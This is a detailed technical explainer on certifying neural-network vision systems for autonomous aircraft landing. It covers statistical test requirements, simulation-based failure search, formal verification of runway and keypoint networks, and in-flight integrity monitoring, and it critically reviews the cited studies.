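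Consecutive video images are also not independent tests. In Daedalean's data, errors took up to 3.5 seconds, or 21 images, to become uncorrelated. Collecting a million images at six per second takes about 46 hours but yields only about 47,000 independent measurements, which increases the margin from 0.029 to about 0.13. A camera taking 30 images a second would collect a million in nine hours, but fewer than 10,000 of the measurements would be independent, and the margin would be about 0.3.

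Even this correction is probably too small, because the team subtracted the average error of each approach before calculating the correlation between its images. The calculation therefore misses any error that stays constant throughout an approach. The biased runway would produce the same error on every approach, so the relevant sample size for such errors is the number of different runways. Daedalean had data from 14 airports.

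The bounds also describe the average and spread of the errors, but an accident would more likely result from one very large error. If the errors were exactly normal, the spread would determine how often large errors occur. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the errors were approximately normal but deviated from normality in the extremes, which matter most for safety.

### How many approaches would be enough

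Counting failures avoids any assumption about the shape of the errors. Suppose that a system fails on each approach with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n approaches without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

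| Approaches without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 18, as in the 2021 test if all had succeeded | 15% |
| 30, the number of automatic landings in Airbus's ATTOL project | 10% |
| 100, typical of certification flight tests | 3% |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ |

A system that fails on one approach in seven could thus still have flown eighteen faultless approaches. With two failures, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 31%. Neither figure estimates the failure rate in service, because the team chose some approaches for their difficulty and flew many to the same runways on the same day.

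The flights in Florida took about ten minutes per approach. At that pace, three million approaches would take 500,000 flight hours, or 57 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Developers could collect approaches more cheaply by recording video on ordinary airline flights, but they would still need different runways, seasons and weather, and an accurate reference position for each image. A single failure would raise the number of approaches needed to about 4.7 million. If the developers then retrained the network, its earlier approaches without a failure would no longer count fully, because the new weights could fail on approaches the old ones had handled correctly.

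Dividing the safety target between the guidance and a monitor reduces the testing needed only if engineers can produce realistic errors on purpose, most obviously in a simulator. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁵, for instance, the guidance may be wrong on one approach in 100 if the monitor misses only one error in 1,000. About 300 faultless approaches would support the claim for the guidance, but supporting the claim for the monitor would take about 3,000 cases of wrong guidance, all of them caught. If the guidance is wrong on 1% of approaches, collecting that many cases takes about 300,000 approaches, the same number needed to demonstrate 10⁻⁵ directly.

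### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulating approaches costs less than flying them, but rendering millions of images still takes time, and a random sample would consist almost entirely of easy cases. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed a method that searches for difficult cases. They tried it on a prototype network that locates runways in X-Plane images, varying the glide slope from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They counted a failure when the network missed the runway.

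Write x for a combination of glide slope and distance, p(x) for how likely it is in service, and f(x) for the outcome, which is 1 if the network fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is then

P = ∫ f(x) · p(x) dx

Evaluating f means rendering an image and running the network. The method therefore builds a surrogate, a much faster statistical model that predicts f for combinations nobody has tried and indicates how uncertain each prediction is. In every round, the software chooses three new combinations to test:

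- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to discover failures in unexplored conditions
- one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate that boundary more precisely
- one inside a predicted failure region, in proportion to how likely the conditions are in service

The choices favour likely conditions at first and pay more attention to unlikely ones in later rounds. After each round the software updates the surrogate with the three results. At the end it evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 combinations and calculates

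P ≈ Σ p(xᵢ) · g(xᵢ) / Σ p(xᵢ)

where g is 1 wherever the surrogate predicts a failure. This is a form of importance sampling, in which engineers test rare conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it by weighting the results.

Moss and colleagues checked the method on artificial problems with known answers, where it needed far fewer tests than random sampling for the same accuracy. On one problem that imitated the shape of the runway network's failure region, random sampling produced no estimate within its budget of about 250,000 samples. The runway network's true failure probability is unknown, so nobody can check the method's estimate of it in the same way. At the time, the team said the method was supplementing the FAA certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

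The estimate depends heavily on the distribution p(x), which the engineers have to supply. Moss and colleagues assumed that glide slopes are normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Under this assumption, a network that failed on every approach steeper than 5 degrees would fail about three times in 100,000. With a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, the figure for the same network and images would be 43 in 100,000, about 14 times as high. The team suggests learning the distribution from records of real flights. This would help, but the steep approaches that most affect the estimate are rare and have the fewest records.

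The estimate also depends on how realistic X-Plane is. The detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on images from every other generator, so X-Plane runways look different enough to change how a network performs. A network might handle a clean simulated runway but miss the real one, or fail on an oddity of the simulator that doesn't occur in real flight. More simulated images would make the estimate more precise without correcting either error.

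The runway example also varies only two quantities, although light, weather, scenery and the aircraft's attitude affect the image too. An equally fine grid would need more than 10¹⁶ points for six quantities, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the grid method may not scale. Their failure count includes missed runways but not misplaced corners, which could be more dangerous because the guidance continues. Each test is a single image, and a tracker can bridge isolated misses, so the result is not a failure rate per landing.

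The method is more convincing for finding weaknesses than for measuring a rate of 10⁻⁶. Engineers can reproduce the conditions of each simulated failure in flight to see whether the real camera has the same problem. If it does, they can collect more training images under those conditions or tighten the ODD. Even if the search finds no failures, a small region of failure may lie between the tested points, because the surrogate assumes that similar conditions usually give similar results. Ruling out such a region requires a proof that covers every input in a set, and Moss and colleagues note that proof methods still had difficulty with large networks.

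## Formal verification of the vision network

Testing always leaves some inputs untried, and a network may fail on any of them. Formal verification tries to close this gap by proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a defined set. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, the property is

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

The input set X might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. The output set Y might contain every output that puts a runway corner within two pixels of its true position. The proof covers every image in X, including those no camera has taken, but no image outside X. It holds for only one set of weights, so developers who retrain or quantise the network have to prove the property again.

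### Working out the bounds

The quickest method is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Most units apply the function max(0, z), called a ReLU, to a weighted sum z of their inputs.

A small example shows how this works. Let x, between −1 and 1, be a change in the brightness of an image, and let y be the resulting shift of a runway corner in pixels. The network has two ReLU units:

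h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The sum entering the first unit lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The sum entering the second lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible y is then 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1, and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1.

These bounds are correct but loose, because y actually stays between 0 and 0.5. For y to reach 1, h₁ would have to be 1 and h₂ would have to be 0, but the first requires x = 1 and the second requires x to be at most 0.5. The method keeps a range for each unit but does not record that both units depend on the same x. In a deep network, the bounds can get looser with every layer.

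Verification becomes difficult at ReLUs that may be on or off because their inputs can be positive or negative. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), a paper on data transmission, compares the methods for handling them. Interval bounds allow any combination of a ReLU's input and output within a rectangle, although the true combinations lie on a bent line. DeepPoly and similar methods enclose the bent line between sloping straight lines, which preserves some of the dependence on x. α-CROWN also searches for the best slopes, which takes longer but gives tighter bounds. In the example, the best slopes give −0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.75.

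A complete solver gets the exact answer by treating each combination of "on" and "off" as a separate case, within which the network is linear:

- If x is below 0, both units are off and y = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 0.5, only the first unit is on and y = x.
- If x is above 0.5, both units are on and y = 1 − x.

Suppose the requirement is that the corner moves by at most 0.6 pixels. This is true, and the complete solver can prove it, but the interval bounds and the sloping lines cannot. If the requirement were false, the solver would find an x that violated it. When a faster method fails to prove a requirement, the requirement may still be true or false.

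The exact answer can take a very long time to compute, because n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. Good solvers rule out many combinations without examining them, but Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, note that verifying some network properties is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Interval bounds require only about as much computation as running the network twice, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022).

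### Small changes to one image

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, applied such bounds to a runway detector in *Verification for Object Detection*. They wanted to prove that small image changes could not push the intersection over union (IoU) of the detector's box below 0.5. IoU is the area the detector's box shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two cover.

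That threshold is lenient, but it would be enough for the cropping stage. With an IoU of at least 0.5, the runway can extend beyond any side of the box by no more than the box's width or height. Tripling both dimensions therefore always captures the whole runway.

The IBP IoU method first uses an existing tool to calculate a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then finds the lowest IoU of any box within those ranges. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a loose bound on this minimum because it bounds the intersection and the union separately, although both depend on the same box. Cohen and colleagues showed that the IoU rises whenever a coordinate moves towards its true value. The worst box must therefore have every coordinate at one end of its range, so checking at most 16 boxes gives the exact minimum.

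Tests of the method used 40 synthetic images, each 256 by 256 pixels, of clear-weather approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. The published layer sizes imply that the network has about 17 million weights and 918,000 ReLUs. It always outputs exactly one bounding box, so unlike a practical detector it cannot indicate that there is no runway.

The table gives the share of boxes proved to keep an IoU of at least 0.5 when the first step uses CROWN, a sloping-line method. White noise changes each pixel value independently by up to the stated amount, a brightness change adds the same amount to every value, and a contrast change scales all the values.

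| Change | Size | Proved with ordinary IoU bounds | Proved with exact IoU bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 38.9% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 69.1% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 32.0% | 58.8% |
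| Contrast | 0.03 | 13.4% | 38.1% |

The team could not verify any boxes when it used plain interval bounds in the first step. That step took almost all the computing time, so the exact IoU calculation improved the results while adding very little. White noise is harder to verify against than a brightness change because it can alter nearly 200,000 pixel values independently, while a brightness change is described by a single number.

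The proofs cover only tiny changes to the image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step of an ordinary 8-bit camera is 1/255, or about 0.004. The white noise in the table is at most a fifth of a step, which is less than the camera can record. The brightness changes are one or two steps, far less than a cloud passing in front of the sun would cause.

A box that the verifier cannot prove stable may still be stable. On one approach, with a brightness change of 0.002, the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34 when the aircraft was far from the runway. Cohen and colleagues interpret this as instability in what they call a toy model. But CROWN's bounds can be loose, so the detector may have been stable. An actual image that produced a bad box would confirm the instability, and a complete solver would determine whether such an image exists.

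The main study on keypoints is *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, by Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023). It applies the same three types of change to U-Nets, which classify an image pixel by pixel. Cohen and colleagues report that the method could prove every case only up to white noise of 10⁻⁸, a brightness change of 5 × 10⁻⁵ or a contrast change of 0.005. On the scale used above, the noise limit is about 400,000 times smaller than one camera step. At a brightness change of 0.05, or about 13 steps, the method could still prove 80% of cases.

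Cohen and colleagues combine the two studies by taking the smaller limit for each type of change, which they call a naive combination. This is not a proof for the whole chain, because a slight shift in the detector's box gives the keypoint network a crop with a different position and scale, which can change the network's input pixels by far more than the original noise.

The pose calculation is also missing. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) criticises the closest earlier work, evidently that of Kouvaros and colleagues, for verifying the network in isolation and only for very slight changes. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) goes further by verifying all the keypoints jointly instead of one at a time.

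Joint verification matters because pixel errors of the same size can have very different effects on the estimated pose. In a LARD 2.0 image taken 6,000 m from a 45 m runway, moving both near corners half a pixel to the left shifts the estimated position sideways by about 3 m. Moving each corner half a pixel outward makes the runway one pixel wider and the estimated distance about 800 m too short. A separate half-pixel limit on each corner permits both errors.

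### Putting the camera inside the proof

A robustness proof covers one image at a time, but during a landing each control movement changes the next image. A closed-loop proof has to cover the whole cycle of camera, network and aircraft, so it needs a formula for the camera image from any position of the aircraft.

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modelled the camera as a neural network. They reduced the runway to its two long edges, drawn on a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel is 1 if an edge crosses it and 0 if not. ReLUs can test whether two lines cross. For each runway edge, this takes 68 units per pixel, or 17,408 for the whole image. The weights come from the camera's optics and the geometry of the pixels, so this network needs no training.

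Perspective requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore describe the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway edges fall in the image, and do the division outside the network. The image then goes to a trained controller with two layers of 128 units, which sets how fast the nose pitches up or down. Together, the two networks map positions directly to commands, and the proof proceeds as follows:

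1. Software divides the possible positions into 4,096 small regions.
2. It uses the aircraft's equations of motion to calculate where each region leads, allowing commands to differ by up to μ from the one at the region's centre.
3. It increases μ to find the largest value at which the aircraft still meets the safety requirement.
4. A solver then tries to prove, region by region, that the network's commands stay within that allowance.

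The solver took 76 seconds per region on average. At that pace, all 4,096 regions would take about 86 hours. The published times cover 500 consecutive regions and 100 random ones. Step 3 took another 2,000 to 7,000 seconds for each value of μ.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network is safe, but they proved only that the aircraft avoids one specified combination of distance, height and pitch for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. At the assumed speed of 25 m/s, the aircraft flies 50 m in that time. They did not prove that it reaches the runway. The simulated aircraft cannot turn, and there is no wind. One example flight starts 1,000 m away and 1,000 m up, which requires a 45-degree descent instead of the usual three. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their method cannot handle image noise and that adding pixels makes it slower. A LARD 2.0 image has 4,096 times as many pixels as theirs.

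*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) describes a related analysis of a small vertical-landing aircraft, in which a tool called Verse calculated the positions the aircraft could reach from a range of starting points. In one scenario, which included camera-based detection of the landing pad, the calculated positions avoided all obstacles. However, the team removed some instances by hand because they did not match the real vehicle's behaviour, so the result depends partly on the team's judgement about which instances were realistic.

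### Estimators designed to carry guarantees

Developers can design the estimator so that its errors are bounded, instead of verifying a finished network. In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) put a filter with guarantees around an unverified network.

The filter divides the possible positions into regions. For each region, software calculates in advance which pixels the runway edges could occupy and stores the result as a mask. The filter applies every mask to the camera image and selects the region whose mask leaves lines with the geometry of a runway. If the network's estimate falls outside that region, the filter replaces it with the region's centre.

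The guarantee assumes that nothing else in view looks like the runway and that no noise affects the pixels near it. A parallel runway, like the one at Vero Beach, could violate the first assumption.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the filter with an event-based camera, which records changes in brightness and so picks out edges well. Their model runway measured 0.2 by 0.3 m. Preparing 27 regions took about nine hours, and together the regions covered only 0.2 m of height and 0.2 m of distance. The camera recorded 1,320 images, but they published errors for only two, both within the guaranteed limit.

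Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, extended the approach to all six numbers of the pose. Their geometric generative model is again a camera written as a network with fixed weights, and it now draws complete runway markings made of 19 polygons. The team used its images to train a second network that estimates the pose, and then tested this network on a regular grid of poses. The theorem limits the error between grid points:

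largest error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε

Here η is the grid spacing and ε is the largest error found on the grid. L₁ limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. δ is the greatest distance between any two poses that produce the same image. The theorem assumes that the whole target is visible and nothing else is in view, although the team describes masks for removing other objects.

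For the runway, the team used synthetic images of markings scaled down to 0.3 by 0.1 m, viewed from 1.2 to 4 m away. The grid had 5.83 million poses, spaced 50 mm and 5 degrees apart. With δ = 0, L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 0.3976, the limit on the position error was

50 × (1 × 0.3976 + 1) + 1,963 ≈ 2,033 mm

The corresponding limit on the rotation error was 31 degrees. These limits are too wide to be useful. The poses lie within a box of 1.2 by 1.2 by 2.8 m, with rotations of up to 20 degrees. An estimator that ignored the camera and always gave the centre of this range would be wrong by at most 1.64 m in position and 20 degrees in rotation.

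The network's median errors were much smaller, at 128 mm and 2.5 degrees. Some classical geometric methods had lower median position errors, down to 23 mm, but failed to give a usable answer for many poses. The guarantee is weak mainly because of ε, the worst error on the grid, so a finer grid would barely improve it. Drawing the existing grid takes about 50 hours at the reported 31 milliseconds per image, and halving the spacing in all six dimensions would take 64 times as long.

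A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes a small enough change of pose produces a proportionally small change in the image. Each pixel is either 0 or 1, so the image jumps when an edge crosses a pixel boundary, however small the movement. If the assumption held exactly, a sufficiently small movement would never change the image, and neither would a large movement made up of many small ones. The team gives no derivation for L₁ = 1. An extra allowance for the jumps might repair the theorem, but the published limit does not include one.

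The value δ = 0 is also an estimate. It means that no two poses on the grid produced the same image, but the team acknowledges that poses close enough together always do.

Ladner and colleagues compute a set of poses guaranteed to contain the aircraft's true pose, without relying on a trained estimator's accuracy. Their software divides the possible poses into boxes and calculates, for each box, every pixel the runway markings could occupy. It then discards the boxes that are inconsistent with the camera image and narrows down the rest. A noisier image usually gives a larger set. The method allows a limited number of false pixels but assumes that noise never removes pixels along the edges of the markings. They report tight sets of poses in experiments with synthetic images and with noisy real ones.

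### Which images a proof should cover

A useful requirement would cover every image of a particular runway in the permitted conditions, but nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. The operational design domain limits the aircraft's position and the weather, but these don't determine each pixel's value. Bougacha and colleagues gave their five generators identical poses, dates and times, yet the images differed enough to affect the detectors. A real runway's appearance varies much more, with fresh paint, tyre marks, puddles and moving shadows.

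The studies above therefore replace the set with one that can be defined. A set of small pixel changes has a precise definition, but it contains only near-copies of an image the developers already have, and the next frame of the same approach would normally fall outside it. A geometric camera model covers a whole range of positions, including ones where nobody has taken a photograph, but its images are line drawings or flat white shapes.

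Katz, Corso and colleagues tried to combine coverage with realism in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), a study of aircraft taxiing. They trained an image generator to produce a plausible camera image for any state of the aircraft, then connected it to the controller. Santa Cruz and colleagues explain that the combined network is easier to analyze because it has far fewer inputs than an image has pixels. Such a generator can also learn textures that a geometric model leaves out. Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have checked these generators only on samples, so the generated images are not guaranteed to match the camera's.

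This objection seems right. Let G(s, z) be the image generated for aircraft state s, where z stands for the remaining variation. The proof shows that the controller behaves acceptably on G(s, z) for every permitted s and z. To apply it to a real camera, engineers would also have to show that

for every real image taken in state s, some z makes G(s, z) equal to it

An exact match is practically impossible with a few inputs and thousands of pixels. A near match would be enough if a robustness proof covered the difference, but the white-noise proofs for runway networks only cover changes of less than one camera step per pixel.

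Even with better robustness proofs, engineers could establish that the generator's images match real ones only by statistical testing. If a fraction q of approaches includes an image too far from anything the generator can produce, the proof doesn't cover those approaches, so it can only limit the failure rate to q. Showing that q is below 10⁻⁵ would take as many approaches as testing the network directly to show that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁵.

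The same argument applies to geometric models, but their assumptions are easier to check because engineers wrote them down. An engineer can check a chart to see whether an airport has a parallel runway, but it is much harder to find out what a trained generator has failed to learn.

### Scale and certification credit

None of these studies proves a property of a practical landing network over a realistic range of images. Proofs become harder as the set of images they must cover grows, and the number of weights is not the main obstacle. Cohen and colleagues proved properties of their detector for tiny image changes, even though it has more than seven times as many weights as each copy of Daedalean's outline network. By 2026, researchers could cover wide ranges of positions at resolutions of up to 640 by 480 pixels, but only for black-and-white images of known markings, and sometimes with error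 limits too wide to use.

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers of conventional aviation software use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The requirement must be stated in precise mathematical terms, which is easy for a rule such as "warn the crew when two heights differ by more than 50 feet" but has so far been impossible for "find the runway".

The FAA and EASA have not settled how much credit they will give a proof about a trained network. Of the characteristics the FAA wants applicants to measure, a robustness proof best fits sensitivity to small changes in the input. It would not provide another of them, the expected error in use, which depends on the images the camera captures in service.

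An applicant would also have to justify trusting the proof software, because a bug in it could hide a fault in the network. The proof would have to apply to the installed network too. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a flight computer rounds every result. For a limit as small as 10⁻⁸, the rounding error could be larger than the image change the proof covers.

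## Monitoring the network in flight

A neural network produces an output for every image it receives, even one that shows fog, a river or empty sky. Its uncertainty estimate comes from the same weights as that output, so the estimate can be low when the error is large. Tests and proofs on the ground reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because they cover only the images that developers included. An aircraft therefore also needs an integrity monitor, which checks outputs in flight and rejects those that cannot be trusted.

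The monitor can examine the network's input or its output, and the aircraft needs another way to continue safely when the monitor rejects the guidance. False alarms matter as well as missed errors, because a monitor that rejected every image would miss no errors but would make the landing system useless.

### Checking the input

The simplest check compares the aircraft's situation with the operational design domain (ODD). Balduzzi and colleagues describe how Daedalean's system checks that a rough position from GPS and inertial sensors lies within the permitted limits. The software also measures each image's brightness, contrast, sharpness and entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and rejects images outside a set range. Conventional assurance covers these checks because they don't use machine learning. But the position check fails when GPS does, and one reason for adding a camera is to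 provide guidance in that situation.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how much such checks achieve. They trained a small runway detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from the original LARD collection and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. On 20.2% of the test images, the detector made an error, meaning that it missed the runway or drew a box with an IoU below 0.7.

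One of their monitors checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD. Another measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. A third examined values inside the network. Together the three rejected 48% of the errors, but also 39% of the correct results, or 31% of all images.

This is only slightly better than chance. The monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Among the images that passed, 17.7% still contained an error, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. This comparison somewhat understates the position check's performance, because some of the "correct" images it rejected were outside the ODD, where it is meant to reject them. Even so, the monitors missed about half of the errors, far more than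 the one in a thousand that would make the safety targets for autonomous landing much easier to meet.

Dario and colleagues also degraded the test images artificially. The table shows their results for the image-property monitor, converted into shares of the errors and of the correct results.

| Degradation | Images with a detection error | Errors rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
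| None | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Brightness, light | 28% | 85% | 80% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% | 79% |
| Gaussian noise, light | 32% | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% |

In most rows the monitor rejected correct results about as often as errors. It evidently detects unusual images, which is a poor guide to whether the network has got them wrong. Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That seems reasonable for a faulty sensor but less so for haze. Frosted blur is more worrying, because it nearly doubled the error rate while the monitor rejected almost the same share of images as before. Dario and colleagues conclude that the system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

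### Disagreement among four networks

Daedalean's other out-of-distribution detector, meant to reject inputs unlike the training data, relies on the four copies of its outline network. Each copy estimates the six measurements of the runway's outline and states a variance for each. The software combines them:

total variance = average of the stated variances + variance of the four estimates

Suppose the copies place the vanishing point at 59, 60, 60 and 61 pixels, each with a stated standard deviation of 2 pixels. The combined deviation is then 2.1 pixels, but it rises to almost 20 if they place the point at 40, 52, 75 and 90. The copies learned from the same images but started from different random weights, so they should agree on familiar images and may disagree on unfamiliar ones.

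The full calculation also covers how errors in the six measurements vary together. The software divides the result by typical values from training so that pixels and angles are comparable, then reduces it to a single score. It rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Balduzzi and colleagues give results for three thresholds, each a multiple of the score that 99% of training images stayed below.

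| Threshold | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.953 | 0.991 |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 0.964 | 0.986 |
| 1.06 | 0.991 | 0.876 |

Balduzzi and colleagues present these figures as the precision and recall of out-of-distribution detection, but recall rises as the detector accepts more images. Recall therefore appears to be the share of real runways that the detector accepted, and precision the share of accepted images that showed a runway. On that reading, the detector rejected 3.6% of real runways at the chosen threshold, and 1.4% of the images it accepted showed something else.

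The share of unfamiliar images that got through matters most for safety, but neither number measures it. That share depends on how many images of each kind the test contained, which Balduzzi and colleagues don't report. About 1.4% of the unfamiliar images passed if the test had equal numbers of each kind, and about 14% if it had ten times as many runway images. The published examples of mistakes don't help, because they all show real runways that the detector wrongly rejected. These runways were very far away, very close or hard to see.

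The team chose the threshold that gave the highest product of precision and recall. This treats unindicated wrong guidance and lost guidance as about equally bad, although the team rated the first as worse in its own hazard assessment. A threshold based on that assessment would probably be stricter.

The test also used a fairly easy kind of unfamiliar input. The images were false detections collected in flight, so they contained no runway, and their scores were clearly separate from those of real runways. An error that all four copies made in the same way when measuring a real runway would be harder to detect, because the copies would not disagree.

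### Stated uncertainty and calibration

Valentin and colleagues use a single network that states its own uncertainty for each corner of the runway, as one horizontal and one vertical standard deviation. For a single coordinate with error e and stated deviation σ, the usual training loss is

loss = e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

The first term is large when the error is large compared with σ, and the second term penalizes large values of σ. The average loss is lowest when σ matches the typical size of the errors on similar images. Valentin and colleagues' formula gives the second term twice this weight, which would make σ about 30% too small, though this may be only a misprint.

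Calibration is the agreement between the network's predicted uncertainty and its actual errors. For normally distributed errors, about 68% should fall within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a network could output the same large standard deviation for every image and still match the errors on average. The standard deviations should also be small when the image allows a precise measurement, a property called sharpness.

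Valentin and colleagues trained three networks on 10,093 LARD images and validated them on 1,261. They examined the calibration of the smallest network, which typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel. It was well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing each standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use. If every standard deviation needs that increase, about 60% of errors fall within one predicted standard deviation instead of 68%, and about 90% within two instead of 95%.

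Daedalean's networks instead overestimated their uncertainty. On validation images, excluding the runway with biased errors, the combined uncertainty was 1.4 to 2 times the actual spread of the errors. Balduzzi and colleagues found this odd, since four similar networks would be more likely to agree too closely, and they suspected that the networks might be unstable.

Engineers can correct either fault by multiplying the stated deviations by a constant, but a constant that is right for the validation images may be wrong at dusk or over a desert. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images, so they also check its output against the known shape of the runway.

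### Checking the corners against the runway

Their check adapts a method from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A GPS receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the time. If it receives more, it can test whether all the measured distances are consistent with a single position. A faulty satellite usually makes them inconsistent.

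For a runway, the monitor starts from the pose the solver fitted to the four corners. It calculates the reprojection errors, which are the differences between the network's corners and where that pose would put them. This gives eight residuals. The monitor removes any part of the residuals that a small change of pose could explain, divides each residual r by its stated deviation σ, and adds up the squares.

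The result is the test statistic

T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

If the errors are independent and normal with the stated deviations, T follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal variables. The number of free terms in the sum is called the degrees of freedom. Here there are two, because eight measurements are used to estimate six unknowns. The monitor should reject the image when T is implausibly large. The last inequality in the printed algorithm appears to be reversed and would accept exactly those images, but the text explains the test clearly.

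On the validation images, T closely followed the expected distribution. Valentin and colleagues then imitated the network's common failure by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 m in every image, and the new values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one type of error, inserted artificially and always the same size. Valentin and colleagues do not report how often the monitor would miss the network's own errors at a given threshold.

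Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method is weaker when the corner errors are correlated. If the errors agree perfectly, a wrong pose fits all four corners and the residuals are zero. This could happen if the network located a parallel runway of the same size. It would also happen if the database understated both the runway's length and width by 5%, because a pose 5% closer would then fit.

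Small, ordinary errors can agree with one another. The solver can choose a height, pitch, heading and sideways position that exactly match the midpoint of each runway end. The only two remaining checks are whether the widths of the ends are consistent with the runway's length and whether both ends tilt by the same amount.

In a LARD 2.0 image of a runway 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, seen from 6,000 m on a three-degree approach, the network might place both far corners one pixel too low. The solver would then fit the corners almost perfectly but put the aircraft about 20 m below its true height. The monitor would accept this estimate, although the error is about 0.2 degrees, more than a quarter of full-scale glide slope deflection.

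The same geometry makes the clear result for the 184 m shift surprising. Seen from 1,000 m before the threshold, moving the far end of this runway 184 m closer would make it look about 5% wider. In images about 3,000 pixels wide, like those Valentin and colleagues used, that is a change of one to two pixels, assuming a 60-degree field of view. The network's typical stated deviation is about one pixel, so ordinary noise should often hide the change. It isn't clear why the published separation is so much better than this estimate suggests. Another team should try to reproduce the result, and list its findings by distance, before anyone relies on it in a safety case.

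Checking the network's output over time can add some protection. Daedalean's Kalman filter predicts the next pose before it uses the new image, so software can compare the prediction with what the image shows. Balduzzi and colleagues propose monitoring these differences and the filter's uncertainty. This should catch a sudden jump, but a height error that stays constant or changes slowly throughout the approach would look like normal flight.

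### False alarms over an approach

The threshold for T determines how often the monitor rejects good measurements. With two degrees of freedom, the chance that ordinary errors push T above a threshold t is

α = exp(−t / 2)

so the threshold for a chosen false-alarm probability α is

t = −2 ln α

For α = 0.001, the threshold is 13.8. One false alarm in a thousand images sounds rare, but an airliner at 140 knots takes about 80 seconds to fly from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold of the runway. At 30 frames a second, that is 2,400 images. If they were independent, the monitor would raise an average of

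2,400 × 0.001 = 2.4

false alarms per approach, and only about 9% of approaches would have none.

Overconfidence makes this much worse. If the stated deviations should be 20% wider, the true values of T are 1.44 times as large as the monitor assumes. The probability of a false alarm rises from 0.001 to

exp(−13.8 / (2 × 1.44)) ≈ 0.008

or about 20 false alarms per approach. Deviations that are too wide have the opposite effect, with fewer false alarms and more missed errors. Valentin and colleagues argue that slight underconfidence is safer because it keeps the monitor sensitive, but their own description of the test implies that it makes the monitor less sensitive.

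Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but misses more errors. To have one false alarm in 100 approaches, the designers would need α ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶ and a threshold of about 24.8. If a fault shifts the weighted residuals by a total of four standard deviations, the monitor detects it in about 66% of images with the lower threshold and about 19% with the higher one.

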